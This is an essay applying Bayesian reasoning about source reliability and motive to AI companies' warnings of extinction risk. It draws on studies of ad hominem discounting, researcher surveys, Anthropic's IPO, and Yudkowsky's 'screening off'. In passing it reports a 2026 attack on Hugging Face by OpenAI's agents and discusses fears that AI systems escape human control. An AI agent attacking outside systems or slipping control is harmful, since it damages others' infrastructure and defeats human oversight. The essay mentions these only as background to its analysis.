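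For the same reason, a single disagreement can matter a great deal. If four of the firm's roofers warned him and the fifth told him the beams were fine, he could rule out the instruction. Four warnings and one all-clear from honest inspectors would then raise his confidence in the warning to about 99%. That figure is too high, because the model treats honest inspectors' mistakes as independent. If all four had misread the same water stain, their warnings would be little more evidence than one.

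Most groups of speakers fall somewhere between having separate motives and following a common instruction. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of three economists who each predict a crash and turn out to work for the same company. A hearer who had become much more worried after hearing all three should become somewhat less worried on learning this. Colleagues at an AI company may own the same shares, see the same internal results and discuss them with each other. Each may be sincere and well informed, but the tenth to give a warning adds much less evidence than the first.

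### When the message itself sounds unlikely

So far the hearer has used his trust in the speaker to judge the message, but he can also use the message to judge the speaker. If someone tells him that the earth is flat, he will probably trust that person much less and be hardly more inclined to believe the claim.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave this idea a standard form in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model a source is either reliable, in which case it reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case its report has nothing to do with the truth. The hearer doesn't know which. Write h for the prior probability of the claim, r for the probability that the source is reliable, and a for the chance that an unreliable source will assert the claim. After the source asserts it, the probability of the claim is

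h × (r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

and the probability that the source is reliable is

hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

In the simplest version of the model, an unreliable source warns at random, so a, the probability that it gives a warning whatever the truth, is 0.5. For an interested warner a is 1, because her motive always produces the same message. The roofer differs from the model only in that she makes mistakes even when she is honest. Suppose the hearer starts at 10% and thinks the source is as likely to be reliable as not. A warning raises the hearer's estimate to 25% if an unreliable source would warn at random, but only to 18% if it would always warn. At equal levels of trust, a hearer should therefore be moved less by a biased source than by a random one when the biased source says what its bias would lead anyone to expect.

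The second formula shows how an assertion changes the hearer's trust in its source. In the coin-tossing version, a hearer's trust falls from 50% to 17% if the source asserts something the hearer thought only 10% likely. If he thought the claim 90% likely, his trust rises to 64%. In general, trust falls if the hearer thought the claim less than 50% likely and rises if he thought it more likely than that.

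A hearer can come to trust a speaker less and still find her claim more probable. In the example above, the probability of the danger rises from 10% to 25% while trust in the speaker drops by two-thirds. McGrew (2025) makes this point in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* and adds that agreement between independent witnesses can restore the credibility that one of them lost. In the same example, a second independent warning raises trust in the first speaker to 33% and the probability of the danger to 50%. A third raises them to 50% and 75%, and a fourth to 60% and 90%.

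McGrew also identifies an exception. A witness loses no credibility by making a claim that is improbable only because it is specific, such as announcing the winning number in a fair lottery. In Laplace's urn, 79 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn, but if nobody has a stake in that number, hearers should trust the witness exactly as much as before he announced it, because a lie would very rarely have produced it. If the urn had instead held 999 black balls and one white, and he had announced white, he would probably be lying, because "white" is the only lie he could have told after a black ball was drawn. A forecast that AI will kill everyone is more like the announcement of the white ball than that of the lottery number, if a speaker with a motive to alarm people would tend to choose that forecast.

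The effect can make listeners' opinions of a speaker diverge. Suppose two listeners both put the roofer's m at 0.5 before she speaks, but one thinks there is a 10% chance that the roof is failing and the other thinks there is a 90% chance. After her warning, the sceptic should put the chance that she was warning regardless at 85%, and the worried listener should put it at 58%, though both have reasoned correctly. If people who doubt that AI is dangerous are also the quickest to see the warnings as marketing, some of their suspicion may be a sound inference from their doubts. They would go wrong only by counting that suspicion twice. The sceptic ends with a 15% chance that the roof is failing, which already allows for his suspicion, so he should apply his lower opinion of the roofer only to what she tells him next.

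People seem to judge speakers by their messages. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave 99 people claims such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They attributed each claim either to a trustworthy source, such as a specialist nurse, or to an untrustworthy one, such as a drug addict. Another 131 people judged how reliable the speakers were. Participants gave more weight to claims from sources they trusted, and revised their trust according to how expected the claim was. Madsen and colleagues found that trust falls after one improbable report, recovers as others agree, and falls again once people learn that the sources share a background.

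### How people respond to a motive

It is harder to establish whether people discount by the right amount. In the first of two experiments by Hahn and colleagues, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read dialogues in which one speaker claimed, for instance, that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The speaker had read about either one experiment or fifty, in either *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced his listener should be. Both the source and the number of experiments affected the ratings, and fifty experiments reported in *Science* were more convincing than the sum of the two effects would predict. This fits Bayes' rule, in which trust in the source multiplies the force of the evidence.

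In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink called Fizz would give them energy, before and after reading an argument for it. The argument came from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email, and rested on laboratory tests, endorsements by athletes, or the drink's bubbles and name. The source made a significant difference only to the endorsements, which were more persuasive when they came from the watchdog. Hahn and colleagues read this as support for their model, since trust should matter less when an argument is very strong or very weak. But with 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the model would also have allowed several other patterns. No participant in either experiment was told that the source stood to gain.

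*Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) reports an experiment that did mention a motive. Thirty-two psychology students read 16 dialogues in which one speaker relies on somebody's word and another attacks that person. In some of them, a woman has recommended a contractor, and the second speaker points out that her father-in-law owns the firm. The students judged how far the first speaker should believe the claim before and after the attack. Across all the dialogues, the average fell from 50% to 37%. When the first speaker had strongly believed the recommendation, it fell from 68% to 51% after the father-in-law was mentioned.

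The drop is in the right direction, and Oaksford and Hahn report that a Bayesian model fits the results very well. But the second speaker also says outright that the woman's recommendation is bad, so some of the drop may come from believing him rather than from discounting her word. The students also didn't say what anyone should have thought of the contractor before her recommendation. Oaksford and Hahn calculated this prior from the other ratings, so the experiment can't show independently whether people stop at the prior, as they should, or fall below it.

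Their model does explain why the same attack on a source can greatly weaken belief in one claim and only slightly weaken it in another. A hearer who is 50% confident in a claim and almost fully trusts the source will rise to 99.5% when the source asserts it, then drop to 75% if he learns something that halves his trust. If he starts at 80%, the same discovery takes him only from 99.9% to 92%. A patient who finds out that her doctor smokes will still believe that smoking is harmful, because she had plenty of reasons to believe it before the doctor spoke.

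Some theorists of argument hold that an attack that breaks people's rules of fair discussion should not change belief. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, tested this with an experiment in which belief could change by degrees. They concluded that people respond to whether an attack bears on the truth of the claim, and that jurors are very unlikely to be able to ignore a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, found in three experiments that people are similarly sensitive to probabilities when somebody condemns an idea because Hitler held it.

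*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these studies, suggests that people discount a claim for some criticisms and overlook others. First 439 American students and then 199 adults from across the country read a series of invented or unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone, and others came with an attack: the study had no control group, the scientist had been a paid consultant for the manufacturer for eight years, he had faked data in this study or an earlier one, his university had low standards, or his colleagues thought him sloppy. Participants rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point scale.

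| Attack | Change among students | Change among adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| Faked data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Faked data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Degree from a weak university | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Reputation for sloppiness | −0.15 | −0.12 |

An attack citing a conflict of interest did about as much damage as one citing a flaw in the research, though Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the research to do more harm than attacks on the researcher. The two attacks on competence had no significant effect, and the other four did not differ significantly from one another.

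Participants seem to have been alert to motives and rather indifferent to incompetence. This is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule, since a sloppy researcher can produce as many false findings as a bribed one. They may reasonably have thought a rumour of sloppiness less informative than eight years of payments, but it would be surprising if the rumour were no evidence at all. Readers who judge AI warnings the same way will scrutinise a speaker's shareholdings and give too little thought to whether the speaker knows any biology.

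The study does not show whether participants gave the conflict of interest too much weight. A consultant who is paid a fee can still do careful work, whereas a study without a control group can show very little about cancer. Since belief dropped equally in both cases, it seems to have dropped too much in the first or too little in the second. But Barnes and colleagues did not ask what people believed before they read each claim, so we can't tell how far belief should have dropped. In a post on an LSE blog, the researchers called for further studies with different materials.

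### What high stakes change

The size of a danger affects what a hearer should do about a warning he only partly believes, even though it does not affect how likely the danger is. At m = 0.5 the householder thinks there is a 15% chance that his roof will collapse. If a collapse would cost him $100,000, his expected loss is about $15,000, so he should not pay $20,000 for a new roof on the roofer's word. But an inspection that settled the question would be worth up to $12,000 to him, because he would then buy the roof only if he needed it, which would cut his expected cost from about $15,000 to about $3,000. If the roof covered a shed worth $5,000, the inspection would be worth nothing, because he would not spend $20,000 to save the shed whatever the inspector found.

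Now suppose that his children sleep under the beams, and he would count a collapse as a loss of $2 million. Any probability above 1% then justifies the new roof. The decision is the same whether he ends at 47%, 15% or 10%, and he hardly needs the roofer's warning, because his prior was already high enough. Arguing about her motives would be a poor use of the three weeks before winter. An inspection is worth even more than before, nearly $17,000, because it would probably save him from paying for a roof he doesn't need.

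A roofer can make the same calculation, and will find it harder to persuade customers that collapse is 20% likely than that it is 1% likely and would kill their children. Someone who profits from alarm can therefore gain as much by making a danger sound worse as by making it sound more probable. If the danger has never happened, hearers may find its severity just as hard to check as its probability. So they should expect more false alarms about grave dangers than about trivial ones, and should set m higher for grave dangers, unless false alarms about them also harm the speaker more.

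Even an honest surveyor may start to warn on weaker evidence if she would never forgive herself for missing a deadly roof. If she now warns 95% of the owners of failing roofs and 40% of the owners of sound ones, she catches nearly every dangerous roof, which may be what her clients want. But the ratio of those two rates has dropped from 8 to about 2.4, so her warning raises the probability that a householder's roof is failing to only 21%. Although she has nothing to sell him, he should trust this warning less than he would trust her warning about a leaking gutter.

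High stakes thus give the householder reason to believe the roofer less and to check her claim more. Her warning left him 15% confident that the claim was true. A visit from the original surveyor would raise that to 59% if the surveyor also warned him, and lower it to about 4% if she did not.

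## Which way AI companies' interests point

To discount a warning because of the speaker's interests, a hearer has to know which message those interests favour. This is easy with the roofer, who earns $20,000 only if the householder believes her. It is much harder with a company that says its own product might kill everyone, because saying so could attract investors or frighten customers away. Which effect is stronger determines whether hearers should discount the company's warnings or its reassurances.

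People have argued about this since the spring of 2023. That March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter that called for a pause in the development of more powerful AI. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". Critics have since proposed several selfish reasons why company heads might give such a warning about their own business.

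### What each motive would lead a company to say

Serazio explains how a warning might impress investors looking for an enormously powerful technology. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails".

Another suggestion is that a market leader might exaggerate the danger to obtain regulation that its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with, since a safety test or a licence costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.

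Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, proposes that talk of extinction served AI companies as a distraction. In 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, and their concerns included discrimination, information pollution and deepfakes. In his account, talk of extinction made those problems look small and let the companies argue that only they could control what they had made. He thinks Musk had used the same tactic before, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop plans for high-speed rail in California.

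Companies also have reasons not to issue warnings. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy organisations accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Any warnings a developer has published give the plaintiffs evidence of what it knew. Warnings may also persuade governments to restrict the product, or customers to avoid it.

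| Motive | Who would speak, and how | When | In what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressing investors | Companies that need outside money would warn | While raising it | The technology is immensely powerful |
| Burdening rivals | Market leaders would warn | While legislators draft rules | Only licensed or certified developers are safe |
| Distracting from present harms | Companies that face rules on those harms would warn | As those rules approach | The real danger lies in the future |
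| Avoiding liability | Developers would keep quiet | Above all during lawsuits | If at all, about AI in general and not a product on sale |
| Avoiding restriction | Sellers of AI and of its hardware would reassure | When governments consider limits | The risks are manageable |
| Keeping customers | Companies that sell to the public would reassure | In their advertising | AI is a useful everyday tool |

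### Who warns

Scott Alexander's first argument against the selfish explanations is that experts outside the AI companies are as worried as those inside. If salaries and shares from those companies caused the worry, experts without them should be less worried.

His main evidence is a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They answered it in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to a Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The 1,489 respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18%, to human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The survey's age is partly an advantage, because the respondents could not have been reacting to the attack on Hugging Face or to the warnings of 2026. But it cannot show what researchers think now, and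 Alexander's remark that the figures would probably be higher today is a guess.

Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. AI Impacts' survey *FAQ* reports that in the previous round, in 2023, researchers in industry and in universities each gave a median of at least 5%. This partly supports him, but the two medians could still differ, and "industry" includes many firms that have never warned anyone about extinction. A professor may also consult for an AI company, or hope that her students will find jobs at one.

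The companies' publicity is unlikely to fully explain the worry at universities. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome as those surveyed in 2023, and in 2016 OpenAI was only months old and Anthropic did not exist.

A more common complaint is that worried people are more likely to answer the survey. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted in 2024 replied, and 15% of those contacted in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. AI Impacts answers that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". It also found that the median among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was 5%, the same as for all respondents.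 Campaigners cannot have produced that figure. However, these respondents say they have hardly considered the question, so their answers show that the worry is widespread but give little reason to think it correct.

Another survey seems to contradict this one. Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most did not seem concerned about an existential threat. AI Impacts, which has an interest in defending its own survey, gives a response rate of 4% for what appears to be the same study. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily name something else when asked what worries her most.

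Researchers certainly disagree about the size of the risk. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the later survey a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from those quartiles that the field cannot agree on anything. (An AI company sponsored his post, which does not change the quartiles.)

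Well-known individuals outside the AI companies also disagree. Alexander cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. He counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked for Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger. On the other side, Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, who objects that nobody could prove or disprove the predictions. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks an AI would probably fail to make the lethal virus that many of the scenarios require. Alexander's argument holds despite this disagreement, because many people whom no AI company pays are worried.

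AI companies also differ in how they talk about the danger. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. If talk of extinction raised money for anyone who sold AI, both companies should have joined in. A defender of the investor theory can answer that they already make large profits, so they have less need to attract investors with talk of a distant future. That version fits the evidence better, but it covers only a few companies that spend far more than they earn.

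### When they warn

Alexander's second argument is that the leaders of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and Musk in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His warning is weaker evidence than Amodei's, because he helped found OpenAI ten months later and may already have had such a venture in mind.

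According to *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, people who warned about superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI and other laboratories by spreading the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful. Their warnings promoted the technology, although they had intended the opposite.

Profit could still affect how often and how strongly the leaders repeat the warning, and Altman's emphasis has shifted several times. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and in September 2024 he published an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" that did not mention extinction. Two years later he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. He may have been responding to new evidence or to his company's changing needs.

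Kayser-Bril bases his case for distraction largely on timing. He notes that a 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the May statement and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This suggests that the warnings were useful to the companies, but it doesn't show that the companies gave them for that purpose. In March 2023 OpenAI had also released GPT-4, which was much more capable than its predecessors and could have alarmed people who had never heard of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed a powerful story and used it.

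The timing of the 2026 warnings fits both self-interest and real fear. The alarm peaked in September, between OpenAI's confidential filing in June and Anthropic's share sale in November, but it also followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and anyone frightened by that attack would have spoken up in the same weeks. A better test would be a time when a company was raising money and nothing alarming had just happened. The autumn of 2024 may be such a time. Anthropic was seeking investors, and Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how good life with powerful AI could be. A critic may reply that the essay was advertising too, and perhaps it was. But if hopeful essays and warnings of extinction both count as support for the theory that companies' statements are advertising, neither is much evidence for it.

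Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold the shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had projected, and they closed the first day 17% above the sale price, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Anthropic's warnings did not prevent the sale, but they may have raised or lowered the total price by billions of dollars, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without them.

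### What they tell different audiences

Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. So when companies advertise to customers, they present AI as a helpful tool, as one would expect if they thought fear was bad for business. If warnings of extinction are a sales pitch, the companies must be aiming them mainly at investors.

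According to The National, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better versions of itself) while boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Tegmark was among at least 80 researchers, executives and academics who signed the "misanthropic statement" shortly before the company's share sale. The signatories called Anthropic reckless and accused it of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

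If Tegmark is right, Anthropic describes the same capability as a danger to the public and as an asset to potential investors. This is good evidence for the investor theory, but the contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose existential risks to humanity. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) puts that claim at the top of its list of risks. The signatories object that Anthropic is racing to build the thing it warns about, and they do not say that the danger is imaginary.

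The warnings only partly resemble advertising. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a slick paper about its fear that its pickup trucks might catch fire. Ford would never do so, because a truck that catches fire is a worse truck. An AI system might be dangerous because it is extremely capable, so Serazio's explanation is more plausible for AI than for trucks. But the warnings usually add that people may be unable to control the system, which a customer would see as a defect. Jacob Coxon said that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot fully control or understand what they are building. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he also accused both companies of playing down its power, the opposite of what a company would do to advertise it.

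### Sincere and mistaken

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, doubts the warnings but accepts that the people who give them believe what they say. He treats the marketing effect of the warnings as a by-product. He thinks almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that began online among people trying to reason better. He writes that its members' careers, fortunes and love affairs are all tied to the community, and that they have talked one another into extreme conclusions.

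Most of Alexander's evidence does not count against this explanation. Members of a community older than the companies would have been worried in 2013, would work for both companies and charities, and would still be worried after they resigned. The evidence counts against profit as the cause of their belief, but it does not help anyone decide whether the danger is real or the community shares a mistake. If Karpf is right, a hearer should treat a hundred warnings from AI safety researchers more like warnings from roofers at one firm than like a hundred separate inspections.

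Worry outside the community is evidence against Karpf. Only about 10% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they were particularly interested in the social effects of superhuman machines, and the median answer among those who had barely thought about the subject is unlikely to come from years of Rationalist debate. Interviews with insiders are less useful here. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has published videos of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. But as SMARTmania notes, Palisade admits that it found these people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. It could therefore have collected twelve such interviews whether the worry was widespread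 in the companies or confined to one circle.

### What the warnings cost

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the hearer want the same thing. A friend who says she will wait at the north gate is probably telling the truth, because she would gain nothing by sending someone to the wrong gate. When their interests conflict, a speaker who would benefit from a false message can send it as easily as an honest speaker can send a true one, so the hearer learns little.

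A costly signal is an action that costs more, on balance, for someone whose claim is false than for someone whose claim is true. Suppose the roofer would make a profit of $6,000 on a new roof. She offers to let another builder open up the old one, and to pay the householder $3,000 and forgo the job if the beams turn out to be sound. If she has inspected them with the surveyor's skill and seen signs of rot, she has a 47% chance of being right, and can expect

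0.47 × $6,000 − 0.53 × $3,000 ≈ $1,200

If she never looked, her chance of being right is only 10%, and she can expect

0.10 × $6,000 − 0.90 × $3,000 = −$2,100

Only the roofer who looked would make this offer, so the offer is evidence that she did. This depends on the amount, because a promise of $500 would leave both roofers with a profit, and a promise of $10,000 would deter the honest one as well.

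This kind of promise would not work for extinction. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% allows a nearly 90% chance that everyone survives the decade, so survival would not show that he was wrong. Listeners have to look instead at what speakers give up now.

Some employees have given up a good deal. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he believed this could cost him about $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. Karpf is less impressed and predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job in AI safety within about a week, but a new salary would not replace lost shares in a company about to go public. A researcher who privately thought the danger was nonsense would have had little reason to make either sacrifice, so both are good evidence of sincerity. An employee who warns of the danger but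 stays gives less evidence of sincerity, particularly if the company's chief executive says much the same. Mary Phuong of DeepMind seems to recognise this problem, and in her interview for Palisade she invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

The executives have mostly given up less by issuing their warnings. Signing the statement of May 2023 committed nobody to anything, and Kayser-Bril says that none of the executives who had called for a moratorium that March observed it. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown across the whole industry, so Anthropic would give up little unless others agreed. He went further on the day trading began, writing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on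 AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic had set the price of its shares the day before, so this message cannot have increased the sum it raised. But Anthropic will decide how long is necessary, and an outsider might struggle to tell whether it had kept the promise. The promise will become a costly signal if the company visibly forgoes sales by holding back a model.

Some of the safety research that companies cite would be worth funding even if there were no danger of extinction, because customers want systems that follow instructions. The lawsuit that Moran describes is a better example of how warning of extinction can hurt a company. An executive who gave such a warning without believing it would be giving evidence to the people suing his company in exchange for publicity, though it is hard to say how much that evidence will matter in court.

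Stopping work on AI would be the strongest sign that the companies believe their own warnings, because it would require the greatest sacrifice. Newport argues that if they believed the warnings, they would stop at once and put all their resources into stopping everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He finds both possibilities indefensible. The companies usually answer that less careful rivals would carry on without them. Someone who accepts that answer can believe in the danger and keep building, so the failure to stop is only moderate evidence of insincerity. The answer is also very convenient for the companies. Irving, who is as frightened as anyone who gives it, thinks that the companies exaggerate the need for coordination and could stop on their own.

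### Sceptics with something to sell

Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should also discount reassurances from people with a financial interest in AI. Jensen Huang was running Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, when he told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Limits on training would have cut Nvidia's sales, so Huang would probably have said something similar whether or not AI was dangerous. His remark should therefore reassure people very little, though it gives them no reason for alarm.

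Huang's reassurances also pose a problem for the theory that Amodei warns of catastrophe to attract investors. AI companies spend much of the money they raise on chips, so if alarm attracted investment, Nvidia would have profited too. Critics who hold this theory and also say that Huang reassured people to protect his sales have to explain why fear would help Anthropic and hurt Nvidia. A possible explanation is that Anthropic's value depends on what its models might do in future, whereas Nvidia was already making large profits that new restrictions could reduce.

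Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried about extinction. Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. This is a motive critique, and LeCun can answer it the way Alexander answers Amodei's critics. He held his view for years before he founded the company, and researchers with no stake in it agree with him. The first reply is somewhat weaker for LeCun, because he spent much of that time at Meta, which had its own reasons to fear regulation. He also gains if investors come to think that language models like Claude are a dead end, because his new company is developing an alternative. That interest bears more on his doubts about what language models can achieve than on whether people could control a machine smarter than themselves.

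Smaller interests are easy to overlook. AlgorithmWatch works on the present harms of automated decisions, and David Krueger runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with society-wide risks from AI. Each organisation benefits when the public pays attention to the harms it works on. Newport assures readers "as a computer scientist" that companies can build very useful products with generative AI without advancing towards catastrophe. Readers should weigh this testimony as they would Hubinger's.

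### The danger and the remedy

Most warnings come with advice. The roofer says that the beams are rotten and that the householder should pay her $20,000 to replace them. He can believe her about the beams and still get quotes from two other firms, or find a carpenter who would strengthen them for less. Her interest should make him more suspicious of her advice than of her diagnosis, because she would be paid for only one of the possible repairs. He also depends on her less for advice, since he can compare prices himself, whereas she may be the only person who has seen the beams.

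With AI, too, outsiders may need the companies' word about what an unreleased model can do, but they can work out for themselves who would gain from a proposed rule. Amodei argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make the systems safer. A coordinated slowdown might also preserve the lead of the companies now in front, and it is fair to ask whether a company in fifth place would have proposed it. Karpf treats the insiders' fear as another reason to obstruct data centre construction, but warns against trusting the insiders as allies. He expects them to favour self-regulation, or agreements that industry leaders write and governments enforce, and to drop any promise that becomes inconvenient. The signatories of the November statement also share much of Anthropic's fear but reject its answer,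 which is to build the technology first and more carefully than others would.

A remedy can be right even if the company proposing it would profit from it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, so the case for slowing down does not depend on Amodei's word. Companies have more room to serve their own interests in the details, such as who has to slow down and who checks that they have.

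Hearers also cannot judge the remedy entirely apart from the danger, because a drastic measure makes sense only if the danger is large. Someone who wants the measure for other reasons therefore has a motive to exaggerate the danger, and someone who would have to pay for the measure has a motive to play the danger down.

Companies' responses to actual bills can help show which motive is stronger. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but would have spared most small companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. If OpenAI had been warning of catastrophe to burden its smaller rivals, it would have had no reason to want this law. But a company that sincerely feared catastrophe might have been expected to support the bill, or at least to propose a stricter one.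 OpenAI's opposition fits best with an ordinary dislike of restriction, which gives a company a reason to play down the danger.

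## What changes when the argument is public

People may never work out whether an AI company gains more by warning them or by reassuring them. They don't need to if the company publishes its reasons and they can check those reasons themselves, because then they aren't relying on its word.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains why. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, imagines a man called Arthur who hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and thinks it 90% likely to be true. When a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record makes an equally surprising claim, Arthur thinks it 10% likely. Both then give him equally good technical arguments in full, and he confirms that their references check out. The geologist now has at most a small advantage. But if one speaker gives Arthur a detailed explanation and another gives him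 several leaps of faith, the first stays far ahead even after Arthur learns that they have the same credentials.

### How screening off works

Yudkowsky's illustration is a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the pavement is slippery from one minute after it starts until just after it stops. If the sprinkler is on, there is therefore a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. At night the sprinkler is on 10% of the time, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows that it is night and that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, just as he would if he had no idea of the time. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler:

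night → sprinkler → slippery pavement

Knowing about the sprinkler screens off the night, which means that it makes the night irrelevant to whether the pavement is slippery. Yudkowsky draws a similar chain for experts:

truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who know those arguments tend to believe it. A hearer who knows only what the expert believes can reason backwards, first to the existence of some good argument and then to the truth. But if he has the argument, the expert's belief adds nothing:

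P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The upright bar means "given".

The essay is about authority and does not discuss interest, but the diagram needs only two more items to cover it:

danger → argument → belief → warning ← interest

Another of Yudkowsky's examples explains the last arrow. If someone rolls two dice, knowing the first doesn't help you predict the second. But if you know that they add up to 7 and that the first shows 6, you know the second shows 1. Similarly, a roofer's need for money is not evidence about the householder's beams until she warns him. After that it matters, because it is a rival explanation of the warning.

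Suppose that a screwdriver sinks into the beams of 90% of failing roofs and 2% of sound ones, and that an honest roofer warns exactly when it sinks. The householder starts at 10%, as before. If he hears a warning from an honest roofer without seeing the test, he should rise to 83%. If there is a 50% chance that she would warn him regardless, he should rise only to 17%. Now he climbs the ladder and pushes the screwdriver in himself. If it sinks, he should be at 83% whichever roofer he hired, and if it doesn't, he should be at 1%, even if she is still warning him. Once he has the result, she is exactly as likely to warn him if the roof is failing as if it is sound. The likelihood ratio of her warning is 1, whatever her motives:

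P(danger | argument, warning, interest) = P(danger | argument)

### When it works

The hearer has to be able to follow the argument. Yudkowsky says that to anyone else a technical case is just "impressive noises". A roofer can't show a householder that timber is rotten by pushing a screwdriver into it unless the householder knows that sound timber would resist.

The listener also has to be able to check the premises without the speaker. If the roofer reads out a number from a moisture meter that only she can see, he is relying on her word again. He likewise relies on an AI company's word when it reports on its own internal test.

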